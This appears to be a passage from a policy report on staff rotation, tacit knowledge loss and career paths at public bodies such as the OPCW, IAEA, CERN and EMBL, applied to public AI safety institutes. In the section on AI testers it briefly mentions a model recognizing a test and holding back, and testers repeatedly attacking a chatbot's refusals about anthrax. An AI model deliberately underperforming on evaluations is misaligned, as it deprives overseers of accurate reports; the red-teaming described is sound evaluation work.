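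## What an organization forgets when staff rotate, and how that can be countered

Even a public body that recruits well on fixed terms loses some tacit knowledge each time a contract ends. How much it loses depends on how much of its work relies on such knowledge, which is hard for staff to judge because people often don't notice what they know.

### Why nobody could copy a laser from the papers

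In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, from the Quebec laboratory that built it to American and British laboratories that tried to copy it. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) argued that the usual ways of mapping scientific communities failed to show which scientists shared a way of working. *Changing Order* (Collins 1985) reported that nobody had managed to build the laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something essential by talking to people who had built one themselves, and scientists who relied on a go-between failed.

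In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance too high for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too.

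The length of the lead is easy to write down once somebody knows that it matters. Two other sociologists, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, include such details in their definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can. Much of what leaves with a scientist may be unwritten only because she never realized that a stranger would do it differently. If so, asking her in her last month to write down everything she knows won't help much, because she will leave those things out.

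Not everyone thinks tacit knowledge matters so much. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) calls its significance "moot" in a heading. The article describes how Western laboratories failed for about twenty years to reproduce Moscow physicists' measurements of the quality of sapphire, which caused mistrust between the two groups. A laboratory can also fail to copy an experiment because it has worse equipment or less skillful staff, or because a rival has withheld information. Collins's laser study is still good evidence that written sources can be inadequate even for expert readers, but it can't show how often they are in other fields.

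### Bomb designers and Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of designers to argue that building a bomb depends on skills that people pass on in person. They concluded that if design stopped and the designers trained no successors, a country that wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists this kind of forgetting among the things that could make disarmament hard to reverse.

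Summarizing their argument in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

Scientists at the American weapons laboratories came to share the worry. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), they set up an archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because they feared that the country would otherwise be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. Fialka, in *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, describes the retirement of the designer John Richter, who was credited with 42 nuclear tests, nearly as many as the 45 China had carried out by then. The country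 still maintains its weapons three decades later, which could mean that the archive worked or that the scientists had exaggerated the danger. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still employs people to preserve this knowledge and teach it.

The best-known case is Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads. The government closed the plant that made it, then decided in 2000 to resume production for a refurbished warhead, the W76-1. By then, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the agency in charge had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make the material. Many of the experienced staff had retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, that the agency had also kept few records of the process.

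The new Fogbank was not right at first because it lacked an impurity that the finished product needed. The original raw material had contained the impurity, but the modern process removed it. The first producers hadn't known that the product needed it either, so better records or a long interview with each retiring worker might not have prevented the problem. Continuous production probably would have revealed the need, because staff would have seen the product change when the raw material did.

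The agency says that it has solved the problems and that the new material is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by critics of the weapons program, complains that supporters of new warheads used the loss to argue for designing them, when recovering Fogbank took only some emphasis on making it again. On either view, the country could recover the knowledge, but only after a serious delay.

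Fogbank is weak evidence against rotating staff, however, because the work had stopped. If staff leave after seven years but the work continues, the laboratory always has someone who did the job recently.

### Seven years at the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. In July 1999 its member states adopted a rule that it was a "non-career organisation" whose staff could serve for at most seven years in total. According to the *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the rule covers nearly all professional staff, including inspectors, but not language specialists or the General Service grades, which do support work. EMBL's limit, by contrast, also covers administrators. Because the OPCW's support staff can stay longer than the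 inspectors they help, they may remember how things used to work.

The member states have said little about why they wanted the limit, but in their decisions they repeatedly mention it alongside the treaty's call to recruit from as many countries as possible. If inspectors stayed for life, a country with no nationals on the staff might wait decades for a vacancy.

The rule caused trouble before anyone had to leave under it, because member states couldn't agree when the seven years began. Giving the American view in *32nd Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Javits (2003) argued that counting from July 1997, soon after the treaty took effect, would disrupt the work, raise members' contributions sharply and bring staff complaints to the International Labour Organization. Counting from March 2003, he argued, would only postpone the crisis. He wanted to count from the date of the 1999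 decision and let the director-general extend some contracts during a transition.

That April the member states agreed on a transition, with an average turnover of one-seventh of the covered staff a year, and allowed the director-general to keep some people beyond seven years until 2009 (OPCW, 2003). In 2006 they moved the deadline to 2012, calling this a "one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future" (OPCW, *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy*, 2006). They used the same words when they moved it again, to April 2016, this time only for work on verifying the destruction of weapons and with a ceiling of ten years (OPCW, 2011).

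As that deadline approached, the member states allowed the director-general to rehire former inspectors for up to three years, after at least a year away. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) presents this as an exceptional measure. The member states have renewed it four times, most recently in OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), which calls it "a critical operational requirement". They now require only a break in service, of no fixed length.

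In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their seven years, including 21 team leaders. Junior inspectors were short of experience in 2024 because they had had fewer chances to gain it during and after the pandemic. Even years of working beside an expert may not teach someone the job if there are no inspections to do together.

The old exceptions may have made that year worse. Everyone who had served more than seven years had to leave by April 2016, and an inspector who replaced one of them in 2016 would have reached her limit in 2023. The OPCW doesn't draw this connection, but when many staff leave together, their replacements tend to leave together one term later.

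The member states have added two wider exceptions since. OPCW (2023) allows extensions for a few staff of any kind whom the organization needs for continuity. That year some countries blocked a proposal to rehire former staff generally, arguing that it might further disadvantage regions with few people on the staff, but in March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a version of it, in OPCW (2025). The three exceptions now work like this:

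| Exception | Who can benefit | Extra service | Most posts at once | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehired inspectors | Former inspectors, after a break | Up to 3 years | 20% of inspector posts | 2026 |
| Extensions | Staff reaching seven years | 1 year at a time, up to 3 | 10 | After three years |
| General rehiring | Former staff, normally after 3 years away | Another seven years, once | 20 | 2027 |

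The exceptions haven't turned the OPCW into a career organization. Each of the current ones has a cap on numbers and a review date, and the seven-year limit still applies to most professional staff. Philipson, the EMBL director who thought each exception would be tempting, might still have pointed to the two "one-time" measures in five years. The OPCW's history is good evidence that a strict seven-year limit was too restrictive for inspection work, and fair evidence that an employer can loosen a limit a little and still keep it.

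Some of the OPCW's skills have never been used for real. Under the treaty, a member state can demand an inspection of another country it suspects of cheating, or an investigation of an alleged chemical attack. According to OPCW (2025), no member has formally requested either since 1997, although members have asked for other emergency missions. That period is as long as four seven-year terms, so today's staff learned these procedures from people who had never carried them out. To preserve these skills, the OPCW relies on training and on a core group of staff in its Office of Special Missions.

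### Looser limits at the IAEA, and none in the British civil service

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert material to weapons. According to IAEA's *Professional staff*, its professionals usually start on three-year contracts and normally stay for at most seven years. Much like EMBL's founders, the IAEA says that rotation gives governments their nationals back with new expertise and brings the agency fresh knowledge at all levels. The member states also see rotation as a way to share out the jobs, and have asked the agency to use departures to recruit from under-represented countries (IAEA 2025).

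About twenty years ago GAO recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA to change personnel practices that made it harder to recruit and keep inspectors. The department agreed and said it would press for more exceptions to the rules. The most alarming forecast was that more than half of the senior inspectors would be gone within five years, but this had little to do with rotation. They had to retire at 62, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements*. If so many were about to retire, the IAEA had probably let many of them stay past seven years or hired them late in their careers.

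The IAEA also keeps some of its expertise outside its own staff. In 2022, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, member countries paid for 24 junior officers and for 35 specialists with skills the agency lacked or could not afford. The specialists could stay for one to seven years. Germany trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants, and two Australian laboratories analyze samples. If an inspector leaves, the German trainers can still teach the next one. However, the agency comes to depend on governments whose own nuclear industries it may inspect.

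The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) has also reconsidered its limit on tenure. In IRENA's *Staff Tenure Policy*, the director-general proposed bringing its terms into line with those of other organizations to make it an "employer of choice".

The British civil service, to which the UK's AI Security Institute belongs, has no term cap but still has high turnover, partly because officials often have to change jobs to get a raise. In 2019 the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated that this turnover cost up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That was less than 1% of the civil service's pay bill, so any serious harm from turnover is probably in projects that go wrong or run late. Most of these officials move to another job in government, where their successors can still call them, but a tester who leaves the AI Security Institute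 for a company is harder to consult.

### Staggered end dates and overlap

The cheapest remedy is to stagger departures. In a team of four on seven-year terms, with end dates evenly spaced, someone leaves every 21 months. By then she has worked with one colleague for about five years, another for three and a half years, and the third for 21 months. If all four had started at the same time, they would also leave at the same time, and their successors would have nobody to ask. A new laboratory is especially likely to have this problem because it hires many people in its first two or three years. It could offer its first recruits terms of different lengths, though some of them would think this unfair.

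Staggering contract end dates can't make up for very short terms. Suppose that a quarter of staff resign each year, independently, and that three people in a laboratory understand a subject. The chance that all three leave in the same year is under 2% if they have permanent contracts and about 4% if they have staggered seven-year terms. On two-year terms, it is about 24% if the end dates fall at random and still about 16% if the laboratory staggers them.

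If a specialist is the only person who does her job, staggering contracts isn't enough, and her successor has to arrive before she leaves. Collins's result suggests why this overlap works better than handover notes passed on by a manager, who would be a go-between. Six months of double staffing adds about 7% to the salary cost of a seven-year term, but 25% to that of a two-year term.

Small losses at each handover accumulate. If each handover passed on 90% of the predecessor's tacit knowledge, a post with seven-year holders would keep about 73% of it after 28 years, and a post with two-year holders about 25%. This calculation is too pessimistic, because people also learn from other colleagues and rediscover things for themselves, but it shows why a laboratory with short contracts can't rely on handovers alone. No study seems to have compared similar laboratories with and without overlap between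 outgoing and incoming staff, so the evidence for overlap is indirect.

The newcomer and the experienced colleague must also have work to do together. CERN lengthened its contracts partly so that engineers could be there for a second shutdown. The OPCW's pandemic recruits had senior colleagues to learn from, but there were too few inspections for them to practice on.

### A permanent core

A laboratory can also exempt from the limit a few people who look after systems that outlast any contract, such as a database, a secure computing system or a long series of measurements. These systems need someone who remembers why earlier decisions were made. The OPCW's core group for special missions and EMBL's Senior Scientists are versions of this, although neither organization has published evidence that its core staff preserve knowledge better than good records would.

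Permanent staff forget too, if they stop practicing. The weapons laboratories had Richter and his colleagues for whole careers, but the laboratories still worried because designers who joined after nuclear testing ended could not learn in the same way. Permanent staff who are hired together also tend to retire together. Staggered terms would have prevented the IAEA's expected loss of senior inspectors, and a laboratory that hired its whole core in one year would face the same problem about 30 years later.

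Relying on permanent staff can also stop everyone else from learning. If one engineer always repairs the secure system, her colleagues have little reason to find out how it works, and her resignation would do more damage than a fixed-term colleague's. At least one rotating colleague should probably be able to do each permanent staff member's job.

### Rehiring and alumni on call

The OPCW has the longest record of rehiring. Former inspectors return as experienced staff, and the break in their service preserves the principle that nobody has a career there. The member states also want them to pass on their knowledge through cross-training, mentoring and contributions to technical databases. OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, an advertisement for a two-year post open only to former inspectors, lists coaching and knowledge transfer among the duties.

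The OPCW's member states have renewed the rehiring rule four times, which suggests that rehiring helps. But they relied on the OPCW's own assessments, and the OPCW has reason to favor any rule that supplies the inspectors it needs. Rehiring also leaves fewer posts for newcomers, because a fifth of inspector posts are open to returners. For this reason, the member states restricted it to cases where no other qualified candidate is available.

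Keeping former staff on call is cheaper, because they can answer questions without taking up a post. In EMBL's survey, most former scientists had gone on working with people from the laboratory, so goodwill can last for years. But former staff can only answer questions that someone knows to ask, and nobody at the Fogbank plant knew to ask about an impurity that turned out to be important. For an AI safety body, the bigger obstacle is the new employer. If a former tester works for one frontier company, the body can't show her a puzzling result from another company's unreleased model.

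### Written and executable methods

Written records were not enough for the laser builders and were missing for Fogbank, but software is a better record than a circuit diagram. Someone reading a diagram still has to decide where to put the capacitor, while a program that runs a test includes every step the computer takes, and a newcomer can run it on her first day.

A program still doesn't record why the author chose a limit of 50 attempts, which failed runs she discarded as faulty, or what she had already tried without success. A laboratory can find many of these gaps with little extra work by asking each recruit to reproduce an old result from the files alone, while the author still works there but isn't allowed to help. Wherever the recruit gets a different answer, they look for the cause together and write it down. This would have caught the long lead on the laser, but not the Fogbank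 impurity if both people had used the same raw material.

### What an AI tester knows

Much of the work of testing AI models already exists as code. Shared files can hold the tasks, the instructions to the model, the software that lets it use a computer, the scripts that score its answers and complete records of what it did. The UK institute also publishes its testing software. A body that tests models can therefore pass on this part of the job much more easily than Collins's laser builders could pass on their skills, and a two-year contract may do little harm here.

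Interpreting the results is more like laser building. Suppose a new model scores zero on a hacking task. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, run out of time, or recognized the test and held back, or a tool may have broken. An experienced tester reads a few of the records and has a good idea which explanation to check first. She may find it hard to explain how she knows, and a newcomer will then learn mostly by reading records with her and seeing where they disagree. A few months of this, across several models, would probably teach the newcomer more than a long manual.

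Dealing with companies also depends on individual staff. A tester may know which engineer at a company can supply a version of the model without its safety filters, how long that takes, and what the company promised last time but didn't deliver. Some of this should be written down, but too little of it probably is. Trust is harder to hand over, because a company's staff may tell someone they have worked with for three years things they wouldn't tell her replacement. A body could send two people whose contracts end at least a year apart to every meeting, or give the task to a permanent employee. But a permanent employee whom a company has trusted for ten years may also have become too comfortable with the company.

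Other knowledge isn't worth saving. A set of prompts that got past one model's safeguards, or a feel for how that model behaves, may be useless with its successor. If half of such knowledge went out of date each year, only an eighth of what a tester knew at the start would still be useful after three years. Longer contracts would not prevent this, and a laboratory that documented every trick would mostly be recording ones that no longer work.

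The skills most at risk are probably those the body rarely uses. For example, it might have to investigate a serious incident at short notice, and its staff on two-year contracts may never have done that before. The OPCW's untried inspections are the closest parallel. Regular exercises would help, especially if some of the people running them had worked on a real incident. The exercises would have to be frequent enough for each person to take part at least once before leaving.

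## Where leavers go and who gains from their training

When a tester leaves a public AI safety body, her next employer benefits from what she has learned, and that employer could easily be a company whose models she used to test.

### EMBL's former students and postdocs

The best data on people who leave a laboratory with deliberate staff turnover come from Lu, Velten and colleagues (2023), in *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*. They traced 2,284 people who finished a doctorate at EMBL, or left after at least a year as a postdoc, between 1997 and 2020. They searched Google for each person in 2017, updated the results in 2021, and found a current job for 89%. This method is better than the alumni survey that Miller and Hadley reported because it also finds people who don't want contact with EMBL.

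| Work in 2021 | Doctoral students (969) | Postdocs (1,315) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading an academic research group | 22.2% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Other academic research, teaching or services | 10.5% | 21.4% | 16.8% |
| Academic postdoc | 17.3% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Industry research | 15.8% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Science-related work other than research | 18.4% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Work unrelated to science | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
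| Unknown | 10.9% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Many of the people in the last row have probably left academia, since careers outside it are harder to follow online. But even if all of them worked in industry research, the share in industry research would rise only to about 25%. Of the people whose jobs Lu and colleagues found, 80% were in Europe and 11% in the United States.

To see whether careers were changing, Lu and colleagues divided people into three cohorts by the year they finished at EMBL. They compared the cohorts using a Cox model, which looks at the rate, in each year after EMBL, at which people who haven't yet entered a given kind of job do so. This lets the comparison include people who left recently. Those who finished between 2013 and 2020 went into industry research at a higher rate than either earlier cohort. Both later cohorts were less likely to lead an academic group than people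 who had finished by 2004.

Other universities have seen the same decline. Among people who got their doctorates between 2000 and 2005, 37% of those from EMBL and 34% of those from Stanford held research faculty posts in 2018. For doctorates from 2011 to 2015, the figures were 11% and 13%, although these people had had less time to find such posts. The decline probably has more to do with the number of academic jobs than with anything EMBL did.

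Former postdocs with one first-author paper from EMBL were 3.2 times as likely to lead a group as those with none, and those with two or more were 6.6 times as likely. But doctoral students with no such papers went into industry research as often as those with several. So companies in biology don't seem to take the strongest researchers, if papers are a fair measure. AI companies might, because they can outbid universities by so much.

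The study covers only students and postdocs, who would have left almost any laboratory after a few years. It does not include group leaders, engineers or administrators who left because they had reached the nine-year cap. A group leader who leaves at 40 with a strong record probably has a better chance of an academic post than these trainees did, while a technician may find it harder to get comparable work. Miller and Hadley's survey included former staff, but only those who chose to answer. So the data are good evidence of where EMBL's trainees go, but weak evidence of how a cap affects the people it forces out.

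### CERN's leavers

The data on people who leave CERN are worse. *Study on the career trajectories of people with a working experience* (Bianchin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people who had worked there, mostly through the mailing lists of the LHC experiments, so most respondents were visiting physicists, not CERN staff. Only 20–30% of the people contacted replied, and the study did not correct for bias.

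Of the 2,692 people who answered the main questionnaire, 757 had left particle physics. Among the 727 leavers who gave their sector, 58% worked for private employers, 28% worked for public employers, 5% were self-employed and 5% were unemployed. Those with private employers worked mainly in information technology, finance, high-tech companies and consulting.

People's reasons for leaving matter more here than where they went. The most common reason, which 43% chose, was that the path to a permanent post was too insecure, and 24% had failed to find one. Bianchin and colleagues add these figures and conclude that insecurity drove almost 70% of departures, but respondents could choose several reasons, so the true share is between 43% and 67%. About a third (34%) had liked their work but wanted a different field. Three-quarters of the leavers had last been postdocs or doctoral students, and only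 7% had held a permanent post. Some leavers would probably have stayed in public research if offered a secure job.

A smaller questionnaire for theoretical physicists drew 169 replies. Among those who had left CERN's theory department after a fellowship or a short staff contract, 41% went straight to a permanent post and 16% to a tenure-track one. This comes closer to showing what happens after a fixed-term contract at CERN, but the group is small and almost everyone in it stayed in physics. A physicist who had moved to a bank would have been less likely to receive the questionnaire or answer it.

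CERN runs an alumni network of just under 11,000 current and former personnel. According to CERN, alumni are among the founders of 40% of the startups that joined its support program in 2025. The network may eventually provide better figures on careers, but CERN still has to ask members to complete and update their own profiles. The 2025 alumni survey had 982 respondents, according to AlphaGalileo, equivalent to about 9% of the network.

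### Where new AI researchers go

Researchers with AI doctorates have had a different job market. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the first jobs of people who received AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024. Of 459 graduates, 288 (63%) went into industry, 145 (32%) into academia and nine (2%) into government. The industry share is 65% excluding graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other category.

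On that second measure, industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported a figure of 70% for 2023, amid fears that companies were draining universities of experts. But the number of new AI doctorates going into industry barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI therefore doubts that there has been an academic exodus. More recent data from the Computing Research Association (CRA) cover all computing doctorates. In 2025, industry hired 61.4% of graduates whose jobs were known, about the same share as in 2020.

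These figures describe people at the start of their careers, and a tester with four years' experience at a public body might choose differently. They still suggest that a public AI safety body competes for staff in a market where about two in three people go to companies. By comparison, about one in six of EMBL's former doctoral students did industry research.

### The pay gap

The UK institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. According to The Star, many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Those packages were probably offered to the people companies wanted most, so the typical pay gap is likely smaller.

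The gap also depends on what such a package covers. If $2 million is the total over four years, it comes to $500,000 a year, about two and a half times the institute's top salary. If it is one year's pay, it is about ten times that salary. Part of it may be shares, which could end up worth far more or far less than when they were offered.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the choice "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. A stake worth $10,000 then would be worth about $2.25 million at the higher valuation, if the company had issued no new shares in the meantime. Most governments could not offer a researcher anything comparable, so they have to rely on the appeal of the work. The European AI Office has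 to rely on it even more because it pays less than the UK institute.

### Moves in and out of AI safety bodies

No public AI safety body appears to publish where its former staff work. The public record mainly covers directors, other senior people, and a few who have talked about their careers.

| Person | Earlier employer | Role at the public body | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK | Still there in mid-2026 |
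| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | Research director, later chief scientist, UK, from April 2024 | Co-founded Resolution, a research organization |
| Tom Reed | Not reported | Tested models before release, UK | GovAI, a think tank, then 80,000 Hours |
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House | First director, US | Left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Chosen as director, US, April 2026 | Replaced within days |
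| Chris Fall | MITRE, a research nonprofit | Director, US, from April 2026 | Resigned in July 2026 |

Irving had worked on AI for ten years and led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind when he took a government job. He explained the move in *Why I joined AISI*, and he wanted other technical people to consider doing the same. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favorite job to date but said he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He planned to start a nonprofit. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, which studies how to keep superintelligent AI under control. Other researchers from AISI's alignment team have joined him there. Reed, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, had also left AISI for nonprofit work.

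The American moves are messier. Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to MeriTalk. A later MeriTalk article cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized where he had worked. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, based on unnamed sources, in which the Commerce Department chose Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Fall had not worked for a frontier company, but he resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

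Kelly's move is the only one in the table from a public body to a frontier company, and she ran the American institute rather than testing models herself. There appears to be no well-documented move from the EU's AI Office to a frontier company. The table is too incomplete to show that most leavers join nonprofits. It includes only two people who have left the UK institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and would lose at least ten a year at a quit rate of 10%. Someone who founds an organization announces it, while an engineer who joins a company's testing team may only update a profile page.

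The institute could find out where its leavers go by copying EMBL's method. It knows who has left, and finding 10 or 20 people a year online would take a few days. With so few leavers, it would have to publish totals for several years together to avoid identifying anyone. EMBL plans to update its figures every four years and to follow people for 24 years.

### General and specific training

In the early 1960s the economist Gary Becker explained why an employer can't easily profit from teaching skills that are useful elsewhere. He called training general if it makes a worker more productive at other firms too, and specific if it does so only at the firm that provides it.

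Suppose a recruit produces work worth *P*₀ in her first year, her training costs *C*, and afterwards her work is worth *P*₁ a year. If the training is wholly general and employers compete for her, rivals will offer her up to *P*₁. The employer that trained her must match this or lose her, so it makes no profit on her in later years. It can break even only if she pays for her own training by accepting a first-year wage of

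*W*₀ = *P*₀ − *C*.

If the training is wholly specific to her employer, rivals will still offer her only *P*₀. Her employer can pay her between *P*₀ and *P*₁ and keep the rest of *P*₁ for as long as she stays.

Suppose a new tester's work is worth $200,000 in her first year and $300,000 a year afterwards, and her training costs $50,000. If the training is entirely general, she should earn $150,000 in her first year and $300,000 a year after that. If it is entirely specific, the employer could pay her $240,000 in later years, which is more than anyone else would offer, and still recover the training cost within a year.

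Most jobs teach both kinds of skill. A tester at the UK institute learns how civil servants make decisions, and perhaps some classified information about threats. This knowledge is of little use to a company. But she also learns to design tests, build AI agents and interpret what models do, which are skills any frontier company would want. Even her experience with the institute's testing software is general, since the institute gives the software away.

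Employers do sometimes pay for general training. In the late 1990s the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed that this can be profitable when workers find it hard to move, or when other employers can't tell which of them are good. The firm can then pay trained workers less than they are worth without losing them. Neither condition seems to hold for AI testers. AI companies compete hard for researchers, and they can see how good a tester is from the faults she has found in their models.

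EMBL's member states share the cost of its training and most of its former trainees stay in Europe, so EMBL itself doesn't need to profit from the training. The UK alone pays for its institute. If a leaver joins Google DeepMind in London, the UK gets something back through her taxes and her contacts with former colleagues, but it gets much less if she moves to California. An international AI safety laboratory could share the cost as EMBL does, but the split would be fair only if its members included the countries where leavers ended up, above all the United States.

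### Whether the public subsidizes the companies

Becker's theory implies that if companies compete for a tester trained by a public AI safety body, they must pay her what her work is worth to them, so most of the gain from her training goes to her. A company gains only to the extent that it pays her less than that, or that a larger supply of trained testers keeps pay down for all of them. This weakens the possible objection that the body pays to train people whom rich companies then hire.

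She may also have paid for her training already. Someone who could have earned $500,000 at a company but works for $195,000 gives up $305,000 a year, probably more than the institute spends on teaching her. If so, she is subsidizing the government. This applies to people who had such offers when they joined, but not to new graduates who were worth little to a company until the institute trained them. A laboratory that recruits mainly beginners on two-year contracts therefore has much more reason to worry about subsidizing industry than one that recruits established researchers.

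The public may still gain from training people who leave for companies if they do safety work there. But a company that hires a former tester for its safety team might otherwise have hired somebody nearly as good. Suppose half of those who join companies do safety work, and the companies would have filled half of those posts equally well without them. Then only a quarter of the moves add anything, before counting any effect leavers have on how their colleagues work. Nobody has published the real proportions. The case for a public gain is stronger for people who go to nonprofits or universities, because their results are more likely to be public and the institute can go on funding their research.

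Defenders of the AI Security Institute can also reply that the companies trained many of its staff, including Irving and Leung. The institute says its technical staff have worked at leading industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. This is good evidence that the institute and the companies each gain senior staff trained by the other, but the evidence is weaker for junior staff, some of whom came more or less directly from university. The head of the team that attacks models' safeguards is 25, according to The Star, and he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

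Universities, many of them publicly funded, trained many of the researchers in both government and industry, on a far larger scale than government laboratories did. If all nine new AI PhD graduates who took government jobs in North America in 2024 had later moved to companies, they would have added about 3% to the 288 whom industry hired directly. The objection that public money trains companies' staff therefore applies more to doctoral programs than to government laboratories.

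The exchange works only while people can move in both directions. If governments start rejecting candidates for having worked at a frontier company, as the White House reportedly did with Burns, they will still lose testers to the companies but get fewer experienced people back. The institute would then have to train more beginners, and the subsidy would grow.

A term cap would also lead more staff to move to companies. Testers who care most about pay will tend to resign early, whatever their contract. Those who stay until the cap have probably turned down the companies several times, and would then have to look for work in a market where companies have most of the jobs. CERN's survey suggests that some would have preferred a secure public post. A body with a cap could keep some of them in public service by arranging permanent posts in advance at a regulator, a university or another government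 laboratory.

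## Whether former staff carry safety practices into AI companies

Supporters of turnover could count it as a benefit that many testers will move to frontier companies. EMBL's planners wanted departing staff to spread molecular biology through Europe, and former testers might similarly spread careful testing through the AI industry.

The claim is that someone who has worked at a public AI safety body keeps its habits, methods and contacts, and that the company that hires her then tests and releases its models more carefully than it otherwise would have. For this to happen:

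1. Her habits have to last after she leaves.
2. She has to get a role in which she can influence how the company tests or releases models.
3. The company must not have been about to hire someone similar anyway.
4. The company has to keep up the careful practice when it costs money or delays a product.

If each of these four steps held for 70% of leavers, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 24%. At 50% each, all four would hold for about 6%. Even 6% could be worthwhile if one well-placed person prevented a serious accident, but the claim needs evidence for every step, and most of the available evidence comes from other fields.

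The Star reports that in May 2026 four experts at the UK institute were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they kept trying with a custom algorithm. A tester with this habit would not accept a model's first refusal as proof that it was safe, even if her company was about to release it.

### How long habits last

Organizational researchers call the lasting effect of an early workplace "imprinting". In their review *Imprinting* (2013), Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik describe a short, sensitive period, such as a first job, in which people take on features of their surroundings and keep them after the surroundings change. This could well apply to a graduate who learns to test models at a public body. It is less likely to apply to someone who arrives after ten years in industry and learned their habits there. AISI, the UK institute, advertises its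 senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some staff probably brought habits from those companies to the institute.

The best evidence on safety habits comes from medicine, because doctors often train in one place and work in another, and hospitals record what happens to their patients. *Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarizes research on 4,124 obstetricians from 107 American residency programs, which train doctors for about four years after medical school. Asch and his colleagues examined 4.9 million births in Florida and New York and ranked the programs by how often their graduates' patients had complications such as hemorrhage or infection. After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, the risk of a major complication was 10.3% for women whose obstetricians came from the top fifth of programs and 13.6%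 for those whose obstetricians came from the bottom fifth.

The best programs might simply attract the best trainees. Asch and his colleagues checked this using the doctors' licensing exam scores, and the rankings hardly changed. But they had complete scores for only 74% of the doctors, and an exam may not measure how careful someone is. They also compared the programs on the same outcome they had used to rank them, so chance would have produced some gap even between equally good programs. The study is still fairly good evidence that training affects how safely people work years later.

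Few other researchers had looked for such an effect. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (2012) covered 97 studies, and the obstetrics study was the only one that compared patients' outcomes by where their doctors had trained. *Current trend of accreditation within medical education* mentions further work that links doctors' training to conservative treatment, medical spending and, in the Netherlands, complications in childbirth, but these links are all correlations.

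New surroundings can also weaken habits. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed 2,714 American internists who moved to another region after their training. All of them took a certification exam in 2002 and another about ten years later. On some questions the right answer was the least intensive treatment, such as watching a patient instead of ordering a procedure. Among doctors with the same first score, those working in regions where patients saw doctors most often scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on these questions than those in regions where patients saw doctors least often, which put them at the 44th percentile instead of the 53rd.

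This effect is modest, and part of it might arise because the doctors chose where to work. Still, a frontier company could change a tester in the same way if everyone around her wanted to release the model. Doctors who practiced alone also scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than those in group practices, so a former tester might keep her habits better if a like-minded colleague joined the company with her.

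Neither study covers work very close to AI testing. Unlike obstetricians, testers who move to a company have no settled professional standards and no license to lose. Their training may also have been much shorter. If habits take about four years to form, a public body that employs people for two years can't expect them to carry many into their next job. Anyone who hopes that former staff will influence the companies should therefore want longer contracts, even if they support turnover.

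### What firms learn from recruits

Management researchers use patents to trace the knowledge that recruits bring to a firm, because a patent names its inventors and cites earlier inventions. If a firm cites a rival's patents more often after hiring one of the rival's engineers, the engineer probably brought some knowledge with her.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. A move was more likely to transfer knowledge when the new firm relied less on its own earlier work, the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology.

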